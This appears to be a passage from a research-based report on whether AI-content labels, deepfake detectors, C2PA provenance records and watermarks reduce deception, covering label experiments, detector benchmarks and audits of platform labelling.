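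The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones, separately from their general tendency to say "true" or "false". On this measure, *d′*, where 0 is guessing, people scored 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A typical participant would accept about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The decline is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels harm judgement. It is better evidence that labels don't improve judgement much when false claims also come with real pictures.

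The loss for true claims needs qualifying because Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough real posts that used an AI image to illustrate something true, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. News organisations rarely use realistic AI images, so viewers who saw one beside a serious news claim had some reason to be suspicious. The loss for true claims would grow if such images became normal, unless viewers also changed their assumptions.

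The Debrief reports a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which disclosing AI use made misinformation seem more credible and correct science posts less credible. The other experiments found that labels lowered belief in both true and false items, so this result should carry little weight until someone replicates it.

Studies of written arguments suggest that a text can become less credible without becoming less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message changed their opinions about equally whether they believed AI or a human expert had written it, or had no information about the author. In Britain, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made a text seem less accurate without significantly changing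 support for the policy it described. Both studies tested arguments, which can be good whoever wrote them, so their results don't carry over to fake footage of an event.

### Items without a label

Viewers may trust an item because it has no label, even though platforms miss some synthetic items and cheapfakes never qualify for an AI label. Researchers call this the *implied authenticity effect*, after a similar effect of fact-checking headlines.

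Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. Each participant saw six AI images and six real news photographs, and in the labelled groups only three of the AI images had a label. People in those groups rated unlabelled images 0.019 points more authentic on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the label's direct effect. Real photographs gained 0.024 points, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not significant. Much of the extra trust therefore went to real photographs, though the study was too small to determine how much.

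Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. Their estimate for the second experiment, converted to the same 0-to-1 scale, was a gain of 0.008, with a margin of error from −0.008 to 0.022. The German figure lies inside that range, so the two studies are compatible with a small effect that only the German one was able to detect.

How much a small effect matters depends on how many items lack a label. Suppose a platform labels a share *a* of its AI fakes, and there are *k* cheapfakes for every AI fake. Using Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures, a label lowers the apparent authenticity of a fake by 0.091 and the presence of labels raises that of every unlabelled item by 0.019. Labels then reduce belief in misleading items overall if

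0.091*a* > 0.019(1 − *a* + *k*)

Without cheapfakes, labelling 17% of AI fakes would be enough to avoid net harm. With three cheapfakes for every AI fake, the platform would have to label 69% of them, and with five, the labels would do net harm even if the platform found every fake. This calculation is pessimistic because it ignores the extra trust that real photographs gain and assumes that the effect is as large in a feed with few labels as in an experiment where a quarter of the posts had one. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues did find that labels made false claims with ordinary photographs more believable, so the calculation should include cheapfakes. It matters because platforms label far fewer than all AI fakes in practice, as *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) argues.

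### Provenance notes and detector verdicts

In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested provenance notes modelled on C2PA. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants confused the note's credibility with the picture's. When the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some also doubted media that was not deceptive.

Nearly all of these experiments tested labels that cast doubt on a recording rather than labels that vouch for it. YouTube now shows "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when C2PA data confirm it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring this approach, and cite an analysis of 67 papers in which people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. If so, a credible authenticity label has more room to improve people's judgments than another warning. A useful experiment would show viewers a real clip, followed by its subject's claim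 that it is a deepfake, and show the camera label to half of them.

Groh, Epstein and colleagues published the classic experiment on detector verdicts in 2022. About 15,000 people judged whether videos were real or fake. On their own, people were about as accurate as a leading detector but made different mistakes. People who saw the detector's answer were more accurate than either people or the detector alone, although a wrong answer often made their judgments worse. The advice helped overall because the detector was usually right on those videos.

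People who say they distrust automated marks may still follow them. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 67% of the group that saw only correct labels said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some photographs had a wrong label. Neither had happened, though the questions were rather leading. Yet their answers moved with the labels. Dietvorst and colleagues had earlier found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same error. People could therefore stop relying on a detector that makes public mistakes, even if it is better than the experts.

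Clark and Lewandowsky came close to testing how viewers respond to a false positive when they attached their specific warning to the real confession. The share who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%, and the average guilt rating fell by 0.89 points. The same warning lowered the average rating by 1.52 points when the video was fake, so the false warning had more than half the effect of the correct one.

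These figures allow a rough estimate of when a detector's flags do more good than harm. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips, and is used on the 1,000 disputed clips from the theoretical example, of which 100 are fake. Suppose also that each clip has 100 viewers who respond as Clark and Lewandowsky's participants did. The 80 correct flags would stop about 3,150 viewers from condemning an innocent person, and the 90 false flags would stop about 2,150 from condemning a guilty one. If only 5% of the clips were fake, the flags would do more harm than good, with about 1,580 viewers correctly dissuaded and 2,270 wrongly dissuaded. The two effects are equal when about 7% of the clips are fake. This estimate treats both errors as equally bad and leaves out any reassurance viewers take when the detector doesn't flag a clip.

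The estimate also rests on groups of fewer than 40 people, and other tests of false alarms generally found smaller effects. In the vegan influencer experiment, the false warning lowered belief in the real confession from 2.00 to 1.56, which was not significant, and persuaded hardly anyone that the video was fake. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, wrongly labelling a third of the photographs did not significantly change belief in the claims beside them. Hameleers and Marquart's false fact-checks, however, did lower the credibility of a real speech. A false alarm probably helps a liar more when it comes with an explanation or an accusation than when it is a small tag on a post. A politician who publishes a detector's score would also be making an accusation.

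### From surveys to live platforms

All of these experiments took place in surveys. Participants saw either a warning on its own page, which Spearing and colleagues showed for at least five seconds, or a label beside a post they had been paid to judge. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants still admitted that they had missed the label at first, and people scrolling through a feed would miss it more often. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that simulated feeds can record what people click and share, instead of what they say they would share, but participants still know they are in an experiment.

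The data from real feeds mostly concern engagement. *Made with AI* analysed responses to TikTok posts that disclosed the use of AI. According to Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, these posts received about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without a disclosure. Creators largely decide whether to disclose, so the posts may have differed in other ways, but the researchers also ran eight experiments to test the effect. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports separate research in which identical content got less engagement with an AI label. The drop was much smaller for content that AI had only enhanced.

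This seems to contradict Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that an "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on willingness to like a post (−0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations in the two experiments). The content may explain the difference, since their posts were all misleading claims, while much of what people watch on TikTok is entertainment. A viewer who learns that software made a stunt video may withhold a like because the stunt is no longer impressive, even if they never believed anything false, so likes are a poor measure of whether a label prevents deception. A 7% drop in likes is also small enough for a survey to miss.

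Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of misinformation warning labels on Twitter, which found no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, although labels that explained themselves or added context could reduce interactions. That fits the survey results better, since wording also mattered there. But the labels covered misinformation in general, and the study measured interactions, not whether readers believed the posts.

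Measuring belief would require a platform to withhold labels from a random group of users and then ask both groups about the events in the posts. Wittenberg and colleagues call for tests outside surveys, and say they could not tell whether a label's effect fades over time or with repetition. Time and repetition both seem likely to shrink the effect. Until such results are available, it is safest to assume that labels affect belief in an ordinary feed by less than the 0.14 to 0.34 standard deviations in these surveys.

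*Drowning in AI Slop* points out that the loss of engagement could discourage creators from disclosing that they used AI. Someone who posts a fake to deceive people will not disclose it anyway, so a system that relies on disclosure penalizes honest creators and leaves deceptive posts unmarked.

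## Accuracy tests of detectors

The estimates so far assume a detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips. Few tested detectors do that well on recent video, and many do no better than guessing. Their errors also depend heavily on the kind of file, so accuracy in one test rarely carries over to another.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of files labelled real or fake. The network turns each file into a number *x*, and training adjusts the network's weights until fakes tend to get higher numbers than real files. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−*x*), then converts *x* into a score between 0 and 1. An *x* of 0 becomes 0.5, the usual cut-off, and an *x* of 2 becomes 0.88.

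Generators leave traces that detectors can be trained to find. Many build an image up from a smaller grid, which leaves regular patterns in it, as Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *VendorBench-100*. Swapping a face can leave a faint seam or a mismatch in colour. One detector, SBI, was trained to find such seams using photographs that had each been blended with an altered copy of itself, so its developers needed no existing collection of deepfakes, according to Pirogov and Artemev (2025) in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*.

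People often can't see the traces that detectors use. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), viewers watched clips that the generator LTX 2.3 had made from a real opening frame. They called 25% of these clips fake, compared with 24% of real clips, so they apparently saw nothing wrong with the generated ones. Three detectors had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same kind of clip.

Training rewards a detector for using any difference between the real and fake files, whether or not it has to do with AI. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers took the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events, and used nine generators to generate a continuation. One detector, Skyra-SFT, receives the time of each frame along with the picture. It caught 34%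 of the clips from Alibaba's Wan2.2 generator when their lengths varied, and 96% when the same generator made every clip about five seconds long.

Liang and colleagues then replaced the times with frame numbers without changing the images. The gap in sensitivity between clips that ended at exactly five seconds and other clips fell from 49 points to under 2, and the share of real clips that Skyra-SFT wrongly flagged rose from 13% to 45%. In data that the detector's developers released, ending at five seconds correlated with the real-or-fake label, so Skyra-SFT had probably learned to recognise that clip length.

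### The fall in Deepfake-Eval-2024

Developers long tested detectors mostly on academic collections of fakes, where many scored close to perfect. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead tested them on files that people had doubted. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. The files came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection site for journalists and later the public, and from posts that X's Community Notes had flagged. Seven people labelled the files by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of AI generation.

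| Medium | Open detector | AUC on earlier test data | AUC on the 2024 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their own figures for video give a drop of about 41%, but either drop would leave a detector that started near 1 close to 0.5, which is the AUC of random guessing.

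Seven companies let the researchers test their commercial detectors on condition that the results stayed anonymous. The best AUC was 0.79 on video, 0.93 on audio and 0.90 on images, and no detector got 90% of files right. The audio score is probably too high, because the labels depended partly on products like the ones being tested. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they marked it as fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

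The paper also estimates that human forensic analysts would get at least 90% right, but nobody tested this directly. The figure comes from the head of the labelling team, who rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 7% to 9% of them. The labellers could also search for the original recording, which a detector cannot do, and the researchers dropped every file that the team could not settle. The estimate therefore reflects the value of tracing sources more than experts' ability to judge a file by examining it.

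Old training data explains part of the drop in performance. When Chandra and colleagues retrained GenConViT on 60% of their collection, its AUC on the rest rose to 0.82, slightly above that of the best commercial video detector. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) also tested detectors on real-world deepfakes and reported best AUCs of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. University detectors did better than government ones.

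### Compression, shrinking and partial edits

Almost every file that reaches a viewer has gone through an app that compressed or resized it, which can erase the traces detectors look for. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, made more than 500,000 face-swapped images with two common tools, SimSwap and Inswapper, and ran six open detectors on them. Three detectors scored an AUC above 0.60 on the SimSwap images, and only two did on the Inswapper images, where 0.50 is chance.

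SBI did best on SimSwap, with an AUC of 0.96. When the researchers shrank the fakes to 128 pixels, its AUC fell to 0.39, so it usually scored a shrunken fake as less suspicious than a real photograph. Ordinary JPEG compression lowered the AUC only to 0.86.

Another detector, MAT, improved from 0.80 to 0.88 after compression, but Pirogov and Artemev compressed only the fakes. A detector that treats compression as a sign of fakery will do well on such a test but also flag a real photograph that a messaging app has compressed.

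Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by processing real and synthetic clips in the same way. They re-encoded the clips, halved the resolution, cut the frame rate to eight per second and added a news-style badge. They then ran three detectors built on multimodal models, which process text as well as pictures, testing two of them with two prompts each. Average sensitivity fell from 46% to 1.4%. On re-encoded clips, adding the badge alone cut it from 30% to 14%, although the badge didn't change the scene. The detectors also flagged fewer real clips. After processing, they labelled nearly every clip real, so that label was almost no evidence that a clip was real.

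Partial edits are hard to detect because detectors often average their scores over a whole clip. Suppose a forger alters four of the 32 frames that a detector samples from a speech. If the altered frames score 0.95 and the others 0.10, the average is 0.21 and the clip passes easily. In Chandra and colleagues' collection, open detectors were 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces. After retraining, that gap narrowed to 17%, but the gap for edits to objects, places or bodies grew from 17% to 35%.

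The share of fake audio that retrained detectors missed rose by 26% when the audio had background music. A forger may add music only because such clips usually have it.

### A cut-off fixed in advance

An AUC also does not reflect the choice of cut-off. Researchers who test audio detectors often report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the detector misjudges the same share of real and fake recordings. They choose that cut-off after seeing the test results, but somebody checking a leaked phone call has to choose one without knowing whether the call is real.

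Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, tested five audio detectors with cut-offs fixed beforehand. One of their collections had 967 deepfakes and 503 real recordings from social media, mostly Instagram. With the cut-off tuned afterwards, the best detector still misjudged about 38% of both the deepfakes and the real recordings. With the cut-off at 0.5, all three detectors that they ran on the full recordings classified every recording as real, including one that had caught 62% of the fakes with a tuned cut-off.

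Schäfer and Steinebach emphasise that the F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, fell from 91% to 65% on an older collection. This drop probably overstates the effect. The printed figures suggest that they calculated the score for real recordings alone at the tuned cut-off but averaged it over real and fake recordings at the other cut-offs, so the two numbers are not comparable. The social media result doesn't depend on these numbers.

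Commercial image detectors have the same problem. Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 systems on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 of them fake. TruthScan and Hive had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.90, but at the default cut-off they caught only 35% and 30% of the fakes. Neither flagged a real image as fake, so a lower cut-off would probably have improved their results. Neural Defend did best, with an AUC of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 99%.

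Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector on a collection of 79 fake and 21 real images, because a program that calls every image fake scores 79%. One open detector scored 81% by flagging all the fakes and 19 of the 21 real images.

### Video from the latest generators

The newest tests use video from commercial generators. Shykula and colleagues compared 271 real clips of people speaking to an audience, a camera or an interviewer with 2,420 synthetic ones from seven generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. They ran nine detectors, all trained on a dataset published in 2019. The detectors had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on an established set of face swaps and animated faces, but only between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips.

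Retraining helped, but unpredictably. Retraining the best detector on clips from one open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, raised its AUC from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1 and from 0.67 to 0.97 on xAI's Grok Imagine, but left it at about 0.70 on Kling 3.0. Using clips from Wan2.2 instead hardly changed the average across all generators, and using clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it. A developer who wants to keep up therefore has to keep collecting new fakes, and can't be sure in advance which ones will help.

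Liang and colleagues got even lower figures for seven conventional detectors. The detectors' average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57 depending on the generator. With cut-offs set to flag 5% of real clips, the detectors caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, while flagging 5% of all clips at random would have caught 5%. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports similar results for two general video classifiers, with average AUCs of 0.52 and 0.56 across eleven generators.

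Neither Shykula's nor Liang's team tested the specialist commercial detectors, which may do considerably better. For video, the best evidence on those detectors is still the AUC of 0.79 from the 2024 files, and both the detectors and the generators have changed since.

### Chatbots and human viewers

Many people who doubt a picture will ask a chatbot whether it is real. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four multimodal models on 200 real photographs and 1,200 synthetic versions from six image generators. The images were of the kind that people submit in small legal disputes, such as photographs of damaged parcels, spoiled food and receipts. No model classified a real photograph as synthetic, but the models detected only 32% to 58% of the synthetic ones.

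The models were no better at detecting images from their own makers' generators. Google's Gemini 3 Pro detected 7% of the images from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 detected 5% of those from GPT-Image-1.5. The models were also less accurate when their stated confidence was higher. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these detection rates may be out of date.

Tan and colleagues also gave 20 of the pictures to each of 136 people without forensic training, who got 65% right. The quickest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, presumably because people spent longer on the pictures they were unsure about. Unlike the models, people were more often right when they were more confident.

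Two other tests from 2026 gave similar results. In Shykula and colleagues' study, viewers identified 52.6% of the fakes, which the paper describes as barely above chance. But they called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they were not guessing. Averaged over real and fake clips, they were right 64% of the time. In Liang and colleagues' study, reviewers labelled 60% of synthetic crisis clips as generated, along with 23% of real ones. Their detection rate varied by generator and was only 41% for clips from Seedance 2.0.

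Diel and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of 56 papers, which Shykula and colleagues cite, found that people detected synthetic media at close to chance. People did a little better in the newer tests, but they judged muted clips or isolated pictures without a caption, a source or any knowledge of the person shown, and outside a test those clues often matter more than the image itself.

### Real recordings marked as fake

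The table shows each judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, which is how often it called a real item fake. Such errors help people deny that a true recording is real. The false-positive rates for the commercial detectors and Gemini 3.1 Pro are calculated from other figures in the papers.

| Test | Judge | Fakes caught | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted videos, Chandra and colleagues | Best commercial video detector | 77% | about 21% |
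| Doubted images, Chandra and colleagues | Commercial detector with the highest AUC | 71% | about 1% |
| Difficult images, Deshmukh and colleagues | Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Crisis videos, Liang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52–55% | 25–28% |
| Crisis videos, Liang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 3–4% | under 1% |
| Crisis videos, Liang and colleagues | People | 60% | 23% |
| Evidence photographs, Tan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 0 of 200 |
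| Evidence photographs, Tan and colleagues | People | 65% | 36% |

No judge in the table caught most of the fake videos while also correctly identifying nearly all the real ones. GPT-5.5 almost never called a real video fake because it called almost every video real, so its verdict that a clip is real is very weak evidence. At the commercial video detector's error rates, a flagged video is more likely to be fake than real only if more than about a fifth of the videos it checks are fake.

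The crisis clips come closest to news footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged about a quarter of them, so a government that wanted to dismiss a real video of a bombing would have a fair chance of getting a verdict of "fake" on its first attempt. Google's slightly older models wrongly flagged none of the 200 evidence photographs, but a false-positive rate measured on photographs of broken furniture evidently does little to predict the rate on war footage.

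Even the crisis clips are easier to classify than much of what people dispute. Government and other public institutions were the largest source, and reviewers had already rejected poor-quality clips. Shaky footage from a bystander's phone, which has usually passed through several apps, could produce different errors. Some of the samples are also small. A detector that flags 10% of real images would still flag none of the 21 real images in Deshmukh and colleagues' test about one time in nine.

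People rejected real photographs more often than the detectors did, including 51% of the genuine receipts. They may therefore believe a false claim that a document is AI-generated even if no software supports it.

### From accuracy to harm

In all of these tests, somebody has already picked out a file and asked whether it is synthetic. A parent who hears a cloned voice asking for money is unlikely to run the call through software first. To prevent harm, a detector also has to run before the clip has spread, and the people who saw the clip have to learn the result and believe it. None of these studies measured whether that happens.

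Detectors can also get credit for passing misleading files. Chandra and colleagues labelled real footage with a false caption as real, since no AI was involved. A detector could therefore score perfectly on their collection and offer no protection against cheapfakes.

Accuracy tests use a fixed collection of files, but forgers and liars can choose their files and tools. A forger can run ten versions of a clip through a public detector and post the one rated least likely to be fake. The fakes that circulate may then be much harder to catch than the average fake in a benchmark, even if the detector's accuracy on that benchmark was measured correctly.

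A newsroom could test fairly easily whether a detector helps its staff. For each disputed clip, an editor would write down a judgement before and after running the detector, then compare both with whatever reporters eventually learn from the source. If the later judgements are no better than the earlier ones, the detector isn't helping that newsroom, however well it does on a benchmark.

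## Audits of provenance data and platform labels

A detector has to work out from the file itself whether AI made it. Provenance data and watermarks avoid most of that guesswork, but only if somebody attaches them, they remain intact until the file reaches the viewer, and a platform or checking tool reads them. Auditors have tested this by uploading marked files to social media and recording which got a label. In one test of 516 posts, two-thirds were not labeled.

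### One photograph through C2PA

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a protest with a Canon EOS R5 Mark II, one of two models covered by the C2PA system that Canon (2026) began offering to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May. The camera writes a *manifest*, a small record inside the file. In Nikon's version, this includes the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer. The camera then computes a *hash* of the picture, a short string of digits that would be completely different if even one pixel changed. The calculation skips the part of the file that holds the manifest, since adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash. The camera puts the hash into the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. A digital certificate ties that key to the camera.

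When a newspaper editor crops the picture in Photoshop, the pixels change and the camera's hash no longer matches. Photoshop can write a second manifest that records the crop, keeps the camera's manifest as its starting point, and has a new hash and signature. If the editor uses a program that ignores C2PA, the file may lose its manifest or keep one that no longer matches, and an authentic photograph then fails the check.

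The newspaper posts the picture on a social platform, which usually compresses uploads, so the hash stops matching again. A careful platform would check the record when the picture is uploaded and sign its own compressed copies. Other platforms read the record, show viewers a notice and then discard the record, or they discard it unread.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, breaks the provenance check into three steps. The software looks for a signed manifest, confirms that the signer is on a trusted list, and recomputes the hash to compare it with the one in the manifest. AI generators sign their output the same way, but the manifest names the generator instead of a camera.

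### What a valid signature proves

If a file passes all three steps, it has not changed since somebody signed it with a trusted signer's key. Passing does not prove that the scene was genuine or that the caption is right. The manifest may also contain false statements, depending on how well the signer's equipment protects the signing process.

Young and colleagues have the most confidence in files that a company creates and signs in its own data centre, as AI companies do. A laptop's owner can replace the signing program. Security chips stop a thief from copying the signing key but do much less to stop another program from using it. Phones are safer than laptops because Android and iOS can tell whether the owner has removed the built-in restrictions. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results unless it contains secure hardware. So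 C2PA is currently better at certifying an AI company's output than a photograph from a war zone, but someone trying to refute a false denial needs the photograph certified.

In September 2025, Nikon learned that its Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated image as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack, a contributor to the site Nikon Rumors, generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane and encoded it in Nikon's raw file format. He inserted it into a file from a Z6 III that had no C2PA certificate. He then opened that file in the multiple-exposure mode of a certified Z6 III, which combines pictures into one, and the camera signed the result. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the fake, and Horshack didn't have to photograph a screen to make it.

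Nikon suspended the service and then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But PetaPixel found that cameras that already had a certificate could still sign images as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, online checking tools also kept accepting the forgeries because their standard procedure did not check for revoked certificates. Nikon could not change those tools itself.

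Revoking every certificate also penalises honest users. Once verification tools start checking for revocation, genuine pictures signed by Nikon owners may fail along with the fake pug picture. Canon's system adds a trusted timestamp to each record, which could let a tool keep accepting pictures from before a flaw became known. But not everyone who finds a flaw reports it, so some of those pictures could also be fake.

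### Watermarks and public checkers

Provenance data are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the things that can break or remove them. A watermark is more durable because it is in the pixels or the sound.

In a simple watermark, the generator's maker chooses a secret pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each pixel. It makes each plus pixel one step brighter and each minus pixel one step darker, out of 256 levels, a change nobody can see. To look for the mark, the maker takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, flips its sign if the pattern has a minus there, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative results mostly cancel. If the picture has a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the total will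 typically be about 50,000 above or below zero. In a marked picture, it will be around 1,000,000. Even if compression wipes out four-fifths of every change, the total is still about 200,000, four times the typical total for an unmarked picture. Google's SynthID uses neural networks to place and find its mark, but it also benefits from spreading a faint signal widely.

Watermarks are harder to detect after cropping because the checker can no longer locate the remaining part within the pattern. In July 2026, Reuters generated 40 images with Meta's Muse Image, which adds a watermark called Content Seal. According to the Reuters report in GDN Online, Meta's checker verified all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied, according to a guide by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), that the tool was a preview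 and that heavy cropping may remove the signal. EBU staff also saw SynthID's checker miss a Google image when they photographed it on a screen. Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

A watermark usually holds only an identifying number, which can point to a manifest the maker has stored elsewhere. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and similarity searches, and found that 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the file has a valid manifest or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. A compressed copy does not match the hash, so its watermark is good evidence of where the picture came from but does not rule out later edits.

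The public can now check files for some of these marks using Verify, which OpenAI released in May 2026. Its page accepts images, audio and PDFs but not video. Verify looks for C2PA data and SynthID marks from OpenAI's tools. If it finds neither, it doesn't indicate whether OpenAI's tools made the file.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) relied on Verify in October to check a video of a bear cub stuck in a motorway barrier. Verify doesn't accept video, so the fact-checker uploaded a still, and Verify found a SynthID watermark. Hive, a commercial detector, scored a nine-second clip at 92.7% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories concluded that somebody had made the video with OpenAI's tools. The watermark shows only that those tools had processed the still, but the verdict seems safe because the two methods have different weaknesses and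 the distinction hardly matters for a bear cub. It would matter for a photograph of a real event that somebody had brightened with ChatGPT.

Each checker also works for only one company. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, but Google's Gemini recognises only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's Verify recognises only marks from OpenAI's. Meta and TikTok have separate checkers. A missing watermark proves little, so if the subject of a real recording calls it fake, finding no watermark with any of the four checkers cannot prove it is real. Young and colleagues argue that the only reliable protection against such a claim is a signature on the original.

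Checkers, like public detectors, are also vulnerable to what security researchers call an oracle attack, in which a forger keeps altering and resubmitting a file until it passes. Young and colleagues recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks in each file, before opening their checkers to everyone.

### What reaches the viewer

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the Washington Post made one clip in October 2025 with OpenAI's video app Sora, confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and the notice called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. One clip is too few to estimate how often platforms remove credentials, but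 removal by all eight suggests that it was normal practice.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, released a larger audit later the same month. Over three weeks it made 516 posts containing AI images or video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

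Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit in March 2026, which used more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by IPTC, the press industry body that maintains a widely used format for photo metadata, explains the remaining gaps.

| Platform | Share labelled | Marks it read or missed |
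|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read OpenAI's and Google's, missed Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read OpenAI's and Meta's, missed Google's |
| YouTube | about 50% | Read OpenAI's, missed Meta's |
| TikTok | about a third | Missed Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Read some of Meta's, apparently no C2PA data |

OpenAI and Google use different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee but marks its images with IPTC's format, which LinkedIn did not read. LinkedIn and Pinterest probably tied at 67% because each could read the marks of two generators out of three. If so, the figure depends heavily on which generators Indicator chose. Results also varied with the device used for uploading.

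The share of synthetic items that a real platform labels is roughly the share that arrive with a mark multiplied by the share of those marks that the platform reads. If 40% arrive with a mark (an invented figure) and the platform reads two-thirds of the marks, it labels 27% of its synthetic items. That is above the 17% needed to avoid net harm in the earlier estimate of how labels affect trust in unlabelled items. But the 17% threshold assumes no cheapfakes. With one cheapfake for every AI fake, it rises to 35%, so the labels would do more harm than good.

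The labeling rate for deceptive fakes is probably even lower, because the auditors uploaded files with their marks intact, while someone trying to deceive people can remove the mark by taking a screenshot or use a generator that adds none. Audits like these cannot show what share of the synthetic media in an ordinary feed is labeled, because nobody knows how much there is. They also don't measure whether viewers notice a label or what they conclude from it. In experiments, viewers often misread labels, so a platform could label every one of Indicator's posts without reducing deception.

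The Post's result also matters for real footage, because a platform can read a record, show a notice and still delete the record. A reporter who then downloads a disputed video from that platform has no signature to check. If the eight platforms treat camera-signed video as they treated the Sora clip, the camera's signature would not help rebut a politician's false denial. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally. Young and colleagues want platforms to let users download the full record.

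They also expect people to grow more suspicious of unsigned media as signatures spread, the effect calculated earlier for unsigned clips. They mention bystanders who film atrocities without provenance tools. Showing the public only high-confidence results, as they advise, would protect viewers from misleading notices but leave such footage with no notice.

### Real photographs with AI labels

Meta began adding "Made with AI" labels to a wider range of images, audio and video in May 2024. It relied on uploaders' disclosures and industry-standard signals in the files, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. PetaPixel's tests showed that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger it, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. Pete Souza,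 a former White House photographer, found the label on a picture of a basketball game he had taken on film 40 years earlier. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it, according to APH Networks' *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*.

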